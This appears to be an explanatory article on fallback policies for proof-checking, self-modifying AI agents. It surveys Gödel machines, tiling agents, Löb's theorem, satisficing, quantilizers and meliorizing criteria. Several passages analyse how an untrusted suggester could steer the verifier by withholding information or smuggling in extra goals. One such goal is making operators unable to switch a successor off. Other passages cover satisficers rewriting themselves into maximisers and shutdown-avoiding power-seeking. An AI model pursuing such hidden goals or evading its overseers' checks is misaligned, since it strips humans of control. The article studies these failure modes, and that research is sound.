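# What a Proof-Checking Agent Should Do When No Proposal Is Verified

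## What is a verifier-gated agent, and what is its fallback for?

A verifier-gated agent is a computer system that carries out a proposed action only if its verifier accepts a proof about that action. A separate component, the suggester, searches for actions and proofs. It may be large, clever and unreliable, since nobody has to trust it. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, so engineers can keep the verifier small and examine it closely. Researchers first proposed such agents as a way for a program to rewrite its own code without making itself worse.

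Proofs are hard to find, though, and the agent's surroundings keep changing while the suggester searches. The agent therefore needs a fallback, something to do when no proposal has passed the check. It may do nothing, shut down, or hand control to a simple program that engineers verified in advance. The fallback policy, written πfb, specifies what the fallback is for every observation the agent might make. Many designs also use πfb to judge proposals, and the agent accepts a proposal only with a proof that it is at least as good as what πfb would have done. In these designs, a poor fallback makes the agent behave badly when it lacks a proof and can also let it accept poor proposals when it has one.

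### One decision cycle

Fallenstein and Soares described the design in its simplest form in their 2014 paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent makes one observation o, from a finite set O, and chooses one action a, from a finite set A. An action includes both the outward command (such as moving a robot's arm) and the state in which the agent leaves its own software, so rewriting itself and leaving itself unchanged both count as actions. They compare actions by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of that number over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, on a scale from 0 to 1.

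The cycle runs like this:

1. An observation o arrives.
2. The suggester takes o and returns either an error value or an action a together with a formal proof.
3. The verifier checks whether the proof is valid and whether it establishes the target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o)). In words: after this observation, the proposed action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback action.
4. If the proof passes, the agent takes action a.
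5. If the suggester returned the error value, or if the proof fails, the agent takes πfb(o).

In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) specifies that the verifier executes an action if and only if the proof that comes with it is valid. A proposal that looks good but has no valid proof is therefore not executed.

The agent can compare two expected utilities even in a world too complicated for it to calculate either. It needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, so that the suggester can prove things about it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself, gives an example. If a rewrite would double the speed of one of the program's subroutines and take negligible time to install, a proof that the rewrite is worth making may be easy, whatever the exact utilities are. The fallback policy, by contrast, has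 to be a program that the agent can actually run on any observation in O.

### What a checked proof guarantees

A formal theory is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a statement is provable in the theory if some proof ends with it. Fallenstein and Soares suggest ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as the theory T for their agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given sequence of formulas is a proof in the theory, and the verifier relies on this fact.

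Validity alone is worth little if the theory is bad. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so an agent built on one could find a valid proof in favour of any action whatever. Soundness asks for more than consistency, namely that whatever the theory proves is true. (A consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.)

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the agent never does worse than its fallback in expectation, provided that the theorems of T are true. Either the agent takes πfb(o) and does exactly as well as the fallback, or T proves that the chosen action is at least as good. The guarantee also depends on the function EU, which contains "essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". If that model is wrong, even a valid proof doesn't protect against bad outcomes. Fallenstein and Soares concede that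 formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's later versions.

The belief that T is sound has to come from outside T, because a consistent theory of sufficient strength cannot prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers: if the theory proves "if B is provable, then B", it already proves B. For example, let B be the false statement 0 = 1. A theory that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind proves that implication. The same is true of stronger theories such as ZFC.

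None of this is a problem within one decision cycle, because the verifier checks a finished proof and no step requires a proof in T that T is sound. The problem arises when the proposed action is to build a successor that will act on its own proofs. The parent must then establish that those proofs will be correct before they are written.

### Why a proof may be missing

Step 5 of the cycle covers several different situations. The most ordinary is that the suggester has run out of time. Schmidhuber grants that a realistic machine cannot benefit from improvements whose usefulness it fails to prove within its limits of time and memory. A valid proof can also arrive too late to use, because his target theorem concerns a switch at one particular moment. A built-in routine checks whether enough time remains before that moment, and if not, the machine carries on as before. Fallenstein and Soares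 avoid the problem of running out of time by making the suggester an algorithm that always returns something. A real search might return nothing, so its designer has to set a timer that returns an error value if the search has not finished.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives a small example. An engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one, BubbleSort. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or its answer fails the check, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. Sha points out that the system always sorts correctly, even if the untrusted "program" is a human sorting by hand. This is an easy case because BubbleSort completes the same task, only later, while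 most fallbacks do less than the proposal they replace.

The suggester may also return something that is not a proof. A working verifier always catches this, but the agent cannot tell from the error whether the action is excellent or disastrous.

A target theorem can also be true but unprovable in T. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal theory with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. Schmidhuber accepts that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine must pass over improvements that its axioms are too weak to establish, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem at all. Unprovability is always relative to a theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, and anyone can make a statement provable by adding it as an axiom. That helps designers who have time to reflect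 and independent grounds for the new axiom, but not an agent in the middle of a decision. It is unclear how often the problem would arise outside constructed cases, and running out of time looks like a much more common problem for a practical agent.

The claim may instead be false because the proposed action is worse than the fallback. A sound theory cannot prove a false claim, so the suggester will not find a proof however long it searches. The gate is then working as intended, and this is the only case in which a proof is missing because the action is worse than the fallback.

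Finally, the verifier itself may have failed. A crash or a corrupted memory can make it reject everything, or return no answer. Fallenstein and Soares leave this out of their model, where the check simply works. Engineers cannot leave it out, and Sha requires them to show that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple component and that the simple component will still run on time. (A verifier that accepts bad proofs is a worse problem, and no fallback is a remedy for it, because the agent never gets as far as the fallback.)

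In general, the agent cannot tell which of these situations it is in, because it cannot tell whether a longer search would find a proof. A program can list the theorems of a theory, but for theories as strong as arithmetic, no program can decide for every statement whether it will appear on the list. Some theories are decidable, however. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is one of them. Engineers who can state their target theorem in the language of that theory can get a definite yes or no, though the computation may run past their deadline.

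A fallback therefore has to be acceptable whatever the reason for the missing proof. Its designers cannot assume that a proof will arrive soon, because a pause that is harmless for a second may be ruinous over a month, and if the theorem is unprovable, no proof will ever arrive. They also cannot take a missing proof as evidence that acting would have been dangerous. The fallback has to run even when the suggester is still busy or the verifier is broken, and it has to give an action for every observation, including those the designers thought unlikely.

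### Three candidates

The most obvious fallback is to do nothing. Fallenstein and Soares offer it as a starting point. They argue that nobody may be able to write down a policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, but anybody can write down "do nothing", and it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. This last claim is an assumption, and it leaves "doing nothing" ambiguous. The phrase can mean a null action, which is the option of sending no new command, or a default outcome, written ∅, which is the set of outcomes that is supposed to result if the agent does nothing.

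A null action is an empty command that the agent selects from among its commands, while a default outcome is a condition of the world. That the action leads to the outcome is a factual claim about the machinery and its surroundings, and it can be wrong. A car on cruise control whose computer sends no new command keeps its speed, and if the road bends, it leaves the road. A heater that is already on keeps heating. In Schmidhuber's machine, the output is a string of bits initially set to 0, and the effect of a 0 depends entirely on the robot that receives it. Anyone who relies on the default outcome has to show that the null action leads to it in the current state of the world.

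The fallback need not be the null action, either. Fallenstein and Soares discuss an agent whose goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. In their formal version, the fallback is to press the button, so a proposal to leave it alone requires a proof.

Shutdown is the second candidate, and people often confuse it with the null action. An agent that takes the null action receives another observation and may find a proof on the next cycle, whereas an agent that has shut down finds no more proofs and sends no more commands to the processes that depend on them unless somebody restarts it. Shutdown also changes the physical system, since motors lose power and valves move to their resting positions. Whether this does harm depends on the equipment. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, call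 a system fail-safe if it fails without causing damage when a fault occurs. Shutdown is a natural choice for such equipment.

Much equipment does not stay safe when commands stop. An inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced on its lower end, soon falls over whether the controlling computer is idle or switched off. Sha and colleagues therefore provide the third candidate, a safety controller. This is a simple program, verified in advance, that continues to act and keeps the system out of danger. It is the most demanding candidate to design, because designers need a model of the equipment good enough to support a proof and a controller that works from whatever state the untrusted component has left the system in. The other two candidates also need a proof that they keep the system safe, which is easy to forget because they have no controller to examine.

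### Where the design comes from

The theoretical work begins with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003. The machine starts with an ordinary policy for acting in its environment and a program that searches for proofs. It rewrites itself, including the proof searcher, only when it finds a proof that the rewrite has higher utility than leaving the software unchanged. Its fallback is to keep its current software and continue acting and searching. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that allows changes that provably make things no worse, and Fallenstein and Soares adopted this version.

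*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) applied Löb's theorem to the question of whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor of the same design, an ability it called tiling. Its criterion for action accepted either the goal or the default outcome. A year later, Fallenstein and Soares added the suggester, the verifier and an explicit fallback, πfb. They also observed that the Gödel machine's fallback, which is to remain a Gödel machine, causes its own problems. Some later work drops the requirement for proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead.

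The engineering line of work is older and developed separately; Fallenstein and Soares cite none of it. It began in the 1990s with the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues created at Carnegie Mellon University so that factories and defence systems could install new control software without risking a stoppage. In a 2001 paper, Sha generalised the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. In a dissertation written under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

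The two traditions differ in what they prove and when. In the theoretical designs, every proposed action needs its own proof, and the fallback can be as crude as doing nothing. Engineers do most of their proofs in advance, and those proofs are about the fallback, a simple controller. At run time, Sha explains, they let an unproved command through if a check shows that the system would stay within the region where the simple controller can keep it stable.

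## How can a goal be combined with a default outcome?

The simplest target theorem for a verifier-gated agent is that the proposed action achieves the agent's goal. This theorem involves no utilities and no comparison with a fallback. It works well enough for an agent on its own, but it fails when one agent has to decide whether to build another. Early in their 2013 paper, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff addressed this problem with a criterion that accepts either the goal or the default outcome.

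### Why a builder cannot prove the goal

Let G be the goal, a statement about the outcome that is either true or false, such as "the two registers add up to 8". An agent A0 may take an action only if it has a proof that the action implies G. If it finds no such proof, it takes no action. Its builder, A1, works by the same rule, and one of the actions open to A1 is to build A0. (The numbers run backwards: A1 builds A0, and an earlier agent A2 builds A1.)

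A1 therefore needs a proof that building A0 implies G, but its argument covers only the case where A0 acts. In that case, A0 has a proof that its action implies G, and if that proof is correct, G will be true. But A0 may do nothing, either because it runs out of time or because no action achieves G, and nothing in its design implies that G will be true then. A1 has no proof, so it does not build A0, however good A0 may be.

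A1 could try to close the gap by predicting which action A0 will take and proving that it achieves G. But then A1 has already solved the problem and hardly needs A0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want parents to be able to approve successors cleverer than themselves, so they require the parent to reason about all of the successor's possible actions together, without predicting which one it will take. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A parent that follows it has to allow for the possibility that its successor finds nothing to do.

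They therefore weaken the demand from G to "∅ or G", meaning that the outcome either belongs to the default outcome ∅ or makes G true. (In most of mathematics the symbol ∅ stands for the empty set. Here it stands for a set that had better not be empty, since with no outcomes in it the criterion would be G again.)

### The derivation

Write do(a) for "A0 takes action a" and □φ for "A0's theory proves φ". A1 can then reason as follows:

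1. If A0 exists and takes an action a, then □(do(a) → G). This is the rule by which A0 acts.
2. If □(do(a) → G), then do(a) → G. In words, A0's proofs are correct.
3. So if A0 exists and takes any action, G is true.
4. If A0 exists and takes no action, the outcome is in ∅. This is the lemma about inaction.
5. A0 either takes some action or takes none.
6. So if A0 exists, then ∅ or G.

A1 can establish line 1 by reading A0's source code and checking that its motors move only after the verifier accepts a proof. Löb's theorem blocks line 2 when both agents use the same theory, so the derivation assumes that A1 has some other reason to trust A0's proofs. Line 4 is a claim about A0's surroundings that follows from neither logic nor A0's code, so A1 can use it only if its model of the world contains or implies it.

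The conclusion in line 6 is weaker than G, so a builder that requires a proof of G still refuses. To build A0, A1 has to take an action if it can prove that the action leads to ∅ or G. The criterion might then have to weaken again for A2 to build A1, and so on until it requires nothing.

A2 knows that A1 acts only with a proof that the action leads to ∅ or G. If A1 acts and its proofs are correct, the result is ∅ or G. If A1 does nothing, the result is ∅ by the lemma, which also satisfies "∅ or G". A2 therefore arrives at the same criterion that A1 started with, because "∅ or (∅ or G)" is equivalent to "∅ or G". The chain can continue to any length with the same criterion at every link, and A0 can adopt it too. This is why the weaker criterion, unlike the stronger one, suits tiling.

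Each link needs its own version of the lemma. A2 needs one about what happens if A1 exists and does nothing, and A1 needs the same for A0. The set ∅ must also be broad enough to include a world where an idle A0 uses electricity and takes up space. If a designer defined ∅ as "everything stays exactly as it was", line 4 would be false as soon as A1 built anything.

### Two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the criterion with two registers (memory cells that each hold a number) that both start at 0. The goal is to make the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. The payoff is $20 for success, $0 if the registers remain untouched and −$1000 for anything else.

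If the numbers are x and 8 − x, then x(8 − x) = 12, so x² − 8x + 12 = 0, which factors into (x − 2)(x − 6) = 0. The registers must therefore hold 2 and 6, in either order. Suppose A0's suggester proposes 3 and 5 instead. Their sum is right, but their product is 15, and writing them would cost $1000. No sound theory proves that they satisfy G, or that the registers still hold 0, so the verifier rejects the proposal and the registers remain unchanged.

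A1 can build A0 without first solving the equation. It only needs to know that A0 writes nothing without a proof, and that the registers stay at 0 if A0 writes nothing. It can then prove that the payoff will be $20 or $0. A1 can even build A0 for an impossible task. If the product were 20 instead of 12, the equation would be x² − 8x + 20 = 0, which has no real solution. A0 would find no proof, the registers would stay at 0, and A1's proof would still be correct.

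With these payoffs, doing nothing is a sensible response to doubt. An agent that guesses correctly with probability p earns 20p − 1000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is more than $0 only if p is above 1000/1020, or about 98%. But the criterion "∅ or G" doesn't depend on how good or bad ∅ is. If untouched registers cost $2000 rather than nothing, almost any guess would be better than waiting, yet the criterion would accept and reject exactly the same actions, so somebody has to have judged beforehand that ∅ is tolerable.

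### A lever and an unreliable suggester

Another of the paper's examples involves a lever that the agent might pull and a disaster D that lies outside ∅. If the suggester proposes nothing, or offers a faulty or irrelevant proof for pulling the lever, the agent leaves the lever alone and the result is ∅. If pulling the lever would cause D, and D is incompatible with G, then the claim that pulling it leads to ∅ or G is false, so a sound theory cannot prove it.

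The suggester also cannot get the lever pulled by hiding what it knows. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning new premises never invalidate an existing proof. If the verifier's premises are true and imply that pulling the lever leads to ∅ or G, no further fact about the lever can make that conclusion false. The suggester can at most withhold a good proof, in which case the agent does nothing, so a bad suggester cannot cause anything worse than ∅.

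That last statement holds only under a condition on G, because a disaster D that lies outside ∅ may still be a way of achieving the goal. Suppose G is "the building is warm". A fire makes G true, and a proof that an action will start a fire is close to a proof that the building will be warm. The criterion allows every outcome in ∅ and every outcome that makes G true, and the suggester chooses among them. The outcome is guaranteed to be no worse than ∅ only if every way of achieving G is at least as good as ∅. Designers can replace G with "G and not D", but only for the disasters they have thought of, and every clause they add makes the proofs harder to find.

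### What the criterion leaves open

A brick satisfies the criterion "∅ or G". It takes no actions, so building one leads to ∅ (provided ∅ allows for the brick's existence), and A1 may build a brick instead of A0. A1 may also do nothing itself. The criterion doesn't rank achieving G above doing nothing, so the agent's usefulness depends entirely on the suggester. That may be acceptable, since designers put the cleverness in the suggester anyway, but their theorem then covers only the agent's safety and doesn't show that the agent will be useful.

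A successor may also add goals of its own. Suppose A0 takes an action only if it can prove "∅ or (G and H)", for some further condition H. This implies "∅ or G", so A1 can approve A0 just as before. H might be harmless, or it might be that A0's operators can no longer switch it off. MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), which announced the paper, describes tiling as a repeating pattern that includes "similarity of the offspring's goals". The criterion "∅ or G" secures that similarity in one direction only, because it prevents a successor from dropping G but not from pursuing something else as well.

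Extra demands can also accumulate along a chain of successors until no action meets all of them, even if each demand is harmless by itself. The last agent in the chain then behaves like the brick. A1 could stop A0 from adding H to its criterion by requiring that criterion to match its own word for word, but H can also enter through the suggester. If A0's suggester offers only those proofs of G whose actions also bring about H, A0 behaves as if H were part of its goal, and someone inspecting its criterion and verifier would find nothing unusual.

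Safety also depends on the lemma about inaction being true and the outcomes in ∅ being harmless. If another program writes to the registers at noon, the lemma can be false, and A0 can lose $1000 by doing nothing even though A1's proof followed correctly from its premises. The outcomes in ∅ have to be harmless because the criterion accepts any action that provably leads to ∅, as well as inaction. Suppose a medical agent has a patient who may die without treatment. An accurate description of what happens if the agent does nothing includes the patient's death. If ∅ contains that outcome, a proof that some action will kill the patient is also a proof that the action leads to ∅, so the agent may take it.

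The description of ∅ is therefore a compromise. A broad description makes the lemma easy to prove but allows more actions, and if ∅ contains every possible outcome, it allows all of them. More harm is excluded if the description is narrow, but the lemma becomes hard to prove and may well be false. In the register example, the designer gives up nothing, because all that matters is whether two cells hold 0. It is much less clear what a designer should write for a hospital or a power grid.

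### From goals to expected utility

Few real actions guarantee their results, so a version of the criterion for bets would be useful. The obvious version replaces G with a standard for expected utility, such as "∅ or E[U] > $20", where E[U] is the expected value of the utility U in dollars. An agent may then take an action if it can prove that the action leads to the default outcome or is worth more than $20 on average. MIRI called this part of the paper "a very crude extension to probabilistic environments and expected utility", and an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff shows how much the extension loses.

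A bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, so its expected value is $30. (The paper gives $25, but this error doesn't matter because both figures are above $20.) The suggester has seen how the coin landed, but the verifier has not. The suggester proposes the bet only when the coin has landed tails, each time with a valid proof that such a bet on a fair coin is worth more than $20. The verifier accepts the proof every time, so an agent with a standard of $20 only ever collects $10.

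Ten dollars is still better than nothing, but only because of the numbers in the example. If heads paid $1100 and tails cost $1000, the expected value would be $50, so the bet would pass, and the same suggester could make the agent lose $1000 every round. A bad suggester can now cause an outcome much worse than ∅, even though the verifier never accepts an invalid proof.

Expected values, unlike logical proofs, are not monotonic, so new information can reverse a conclusion based on them. Learning that the coin landed tails lowers the bet's expected value from $30 to $10, so a suggester can do harm merely by withholding that information. The proposal itself is also evidence. Suppose the suggester offers the original bet with probability h when the coin lands heads and with probability t when it lands tails. Given an offer, the bet is worth (50h + 10t)/(h + t) dollars on average, which exceeds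 $20 only if h is more than a third of t. If h equals t, the offer carries no information and the average is $30. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, h is 0. A verifier that could do this calculation would be safe, but to know h and t it would need a reliable model of the suggester, which the design was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust.

Their own remedy is to let A0 choose an action only after it has observed every random variable in the problem. The suggester can then no longer hide any of the values from A0, so A1 can trust A0 again. This works for the coin, but as a general rule it loses most of the usefulness of probability, since a farmer must decide what to sow before observing the summer. The formal version also does not include prior probabilities. It gives a variable no value until it is observed, because if A0's theory first set the variable to 0.7 and then set it to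 1 after the observation, the theory would contain the statement 0.7 = 1.

Fallenstein and Soares's agent avoids the trap differently. Its suggester receives only the observation o, which EU(o, a) already takes into account, so the suggester's choice adds no information that the calculation has left out. This holds only if the suggester has no other source of information, which engineers would find hard to guarantee for a large, clever program connected to a network.

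### The trouble with a fixed bar

"∅ or E[U] > $20" is a satisficing criterion, since it accepts any action proved to meet a fixed standard rather than seeking the best one. One advantage is that an agent can prove an action meets the standard without comparing it with all the others, which proving it best would require. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) examined this difference in games where one player tries to keep a running total low and the other tries to raise it. Determining whether the first player could keep the total below a given threshold took less computation than finding the lowest total that player could guarantee. A satisficer also has no need to go to extremes once it has met its standard.

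But the criterion doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine a satisficer with a threshold of 2·10¹⁵ units of utility that finds an action sure to yield 10¹⁶, five times what it needs. The agent might take that action, or it might equally well randomize, with a 30% chance of taking it, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of destroying 10¹⁶ units. The expected utility would then be 0.3·10¹⁶ − 0.1·10¹⁶ = 2·10¹⁵, exactly the threshold. If the agent had better options, it could give terrible actions a higher probability and still meet the threshold.

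Raising the bar reduces the slack, but designers have to set it before they know what the agent will be able to achieve. If they set it too high, no proposal ever passes and the agent always falls back to ∅.

A related weakness comes up in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and it accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 9. A gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected utility of 10, so the agent would accept it even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. One commenter suggested capping the utility of each outcome at 9 before taking the average. The gamble is then worth practically nothing, and the agent rejects it. The cap rules out such long shots, but the agent can still choose any option that passes.

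Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer's simplest way to reach its bar may be to turn itself into a maximiser. An agent that maximises U achieves at least as much expected U as one that satisfices it, unless others punish maximisers for being maximisers. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching its bar, it can also reach the bar by becoming a maximiser, which may be simpler. A commenter gave an example in which self-modification is the only way to reach the bar. Sally, a satisficer with a bar of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her bar. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so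 she rewrites herself as one.

Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its bar has no reason to change, and that an agent that chose a whole strategy at the start, rather than one move at a time, could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. Both objections seem right, and they make "want" in the title too strong. But the problem can arise even if a verifier-gated agent wants nothing. The suggester chooses among the actions that would pass, and if it proposes building a maximiser and can prove that this clears the bar, the verifier accepts.

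Choosing at random among the acceptable actions would take that decision away from the suggester, but it introduces another bias. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) both contain a theorem about a satisficer that picks at random from all the outcomes that meet its threshold. The theorem applies when one group of outcomes, B, contains n copies of another group, A, in the sense that relabelling outcomes turns A into each of n separate parts of B. For example, A might be the single outcome in which someone switches the agent off, and B the many outcomes in which it keeps running. If the values of any utility function are reassigned to the outcomes in every possible way, the assignments that make the satisficer more likely to end up in B outnumber those that make it more likely to end up in A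 by at least n to one. A low threshold therefore does not by itself remove the tendency to keep options open. However, the theorem counts utility functions, and designers do not choose theirs at random, so it is better evidence of what to guard against than of what a particular agent will do.

### Quantilizers and aspirations

The best-known attempt to specify the satisficer's choice is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, for example the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%.

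This gives a guarantee that a plain satisficer lacks. Because the quantilizer draws from a fraction q of γ, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Expected cost is the sum of each action's cost multiplied by its probability, so if no cost is negative, the expected cost also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. If people acting normally would cause some accident once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would cause it at most once in a hundred thousand. The bound holds even when nobody has listed the accident or put it into the utility function, which is a major advantage over adding "and not D" to a goal. MIRI also argues that a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to hand its decisions over to a maximiser, if γ makes this very unlikely.

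The guarantee is only as good as γ. *When to use quantilization* defends the milder assumption that whoever specifies the reward may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Over ten decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ, which gives no protection if the harm comes from the sequence as a whole. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, which model a system that moves from state to state depending on the action taken, and finds a policy in polynomial time. It generalises a version for repeated games that assumes the costs of separate decisions are independent, so it does not settle the case where the harm comes from the combination of decisions.

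Quantilization has a more basic problem for agents that build successors. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it does not seem likely to tile, because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. Quantilization is also hard to combine with a verifier, because its guarantee depends on how the agent drew the action, and a verifier that examines only the action cannot distinguish a random draw from a deliberate choice. An untrusted suggester could pick the one bad action in the top tenth every time and present it as a random draw. To prevent this, designers would have to move both γ and the random draw into the trusted part of the system, which would then have to rank actions by expected utility and would no longer be small.

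In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the designer evaluates outcomes on several measures and specifies an aspiration set, a region in which the expected values should lie. The agent first makes sure that they do, then uses separate safety and performance criteria to choose among the policies that qualify. It never combines the measures into a single number. The method at least addresses the need for separate rules for choosing among acceptable actions. But the aspiration, like the bar of 2·10¹⁵, applies to expected values. A lottery that mixes excellent results with terrible ones can have its average in the right region, and only the additional criteria can exclude it.

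Soares's later tiling agents keep the requirement of a proof but replace the fixed bar with a comparison with the fallback.

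## What if a proposal must be proved at least as good as the fallback?

With a fixed standard, designers must guess what their agent will be able to achieve. A meliorizing criterion avoids this by accepting any action that comes with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares use such a criterion as their target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o)). The standard varies with the observation, so a modest proposal that fails when the fallback would do well can pass when the fallback would do badly.

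### The proof by cases

If the theory T is sound, the agent takes either πfb(o) or an action that is at least as good. It therefore does at least as well as its fallback after every observation, and so also on average, however likely each observation is. This holds regardless of how good or honest the suggester is.

Fallenstein and Soares use this requirement to split a goal they take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a machine that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". They rely on the suggester to make the machine beneficial and on the fallback to keep it from being destructive, so they start with a fallback that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as "do nothing".

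The comparison does make proofs harder in one respect. To meet a fixed standard, the suggester only has to show that its action is worth at least a set amount. Here it also has to show that the fallback is worth no more than the action, and "do nothing" is much easier to write down than to evaluate. The suggester might have to work out what would happen to a power grid if the agent left it alone for an hour. Sometimes it can avoid this by comparing the two options directly, for instance when they differ only in how much electricity they use. When it can't, a good proposal may fail because nobody can prove an upper limit on the fallback's value.

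### A guarantee relative to the fallback

Suppose the fallback is worth 0.50. A proposal proved to be worth 0.55 passes. Another is worth 0.90, but the suggester has found no proof that it is worth at least 0.50, so the verifier rejects it, and the agent gives up 0.40 by taking the fallback. Now suppose the fallback is worth only 0.05. A proposal proved to be worth 0.06 passes, although it is a terrible action by any ordinary standard. The guarantee holds in both cases, but in the second it ensures only that the action is worth at least 0.05.

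The table compares four rules on two proposals whose values the suggester can prove exactly. The fixed standard is 0.40.

| Rule | What the proof must establish | Proposal worth 0.45, fallback worth 0.50 | Proposal worth 0.06, fallback worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | The action is worth at least 0.40 | Accepts | Rejects |
| ∅ or G | The outcome is in ∅ or achieves G | Depends on the outcomes, not on these values | Depends on the outcomes, not on these values |
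| Meliorizing | The action is worth at least as much as the fallback | Rejects | Accepts |
| Safety and improvement | As above, and the risk of harm is below a limit | Rejects | Accepts only if the action also meets the limit |

The fixed standard lets the agent replace a good fallback with something worse. The meliorizing criterion prevents this, but it lets the agent replace a terrible fallback with something only slightly better.

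Comparing with the fallback repairs two faults of "∅ or G". In the example of the two registers, "∅ or G" did not account for the cost of leaving them alone. If that costs $2000 and a wrong answer costs $1000, a meliorizing agent accepts a proposal to write any two numbers, since it cannot lose more than $1000. The other fault was that an agent could kill a patient who might have died anyway. Suppose survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the patient has a 70% chance of surviving untreated. Doing nothing is then worth 0.7 and killing the patient is worth 0, so no sound theory proves the target theorem for killing.

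The meliorizing criterion still compares only averages. If the fallback always yields 0.50, a gamble with a 56% chance of 1 and a 44% chance of 0 passes because it averages 0.56. The rule in the last row could exclude this gamble by requiring, say, a proof that the chance of the worst outcome is below 1%. But the agent uses the fallback whenever no proposal passes, which happens more often under a stricter rule, so the rule protects the agent only if the fallback meets the same limit. Designers who add a safety requirement to the gate therefore have to prove first that πfb meets it.

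### The asteroid

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that a meliorizing agent may settle for too little. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and the agent's current plan saves nobody. Its suggester proposes that it rewrite itself as a program that saves 1,000 people and never improves again. The agent can easily prove that this is better than saving nobody, so it accepts. It then can't switch to a plan that saves everybody, even if a longer search would have found one.

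How bad this is depends on the value of waiting. Suppose a million people are in danger, and further search has probability q of finding a plan that saves them all. If the search fails, nobody is saved. Waiting then saves 1,000,000q people on average, which is more than 1,000 if q is above one in a thousand. The agent never considers q, because the theorem it tries to prove compares the proposal only with a plan that saves no one.

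Schmidhuber argues that his Gödel machine cannot make this mistake. Its target theorem compares setting a bit to 1, which carries out the rewrite the machine has just found, with setting it to 0, which keeps the present software searching. The value of continuing to search includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, weighted by its probability. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for another rewrite. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality. In the asteroid example, the machine would have to prove that q is small before it settled for 1,000 people.

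One objection is that the machine will hardly ever find such a proof. It needs an upper bound on what its future search will achieve, but Fallenstein and Soares point out that it cannot even prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, a later search might produce a "proof" in favour of any policy, including the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than continuing to search. The objection seems to affect even Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine, because the subroutine is part of the proof searcher, and a faster search is an improvement only if the machine can trust what it finds.

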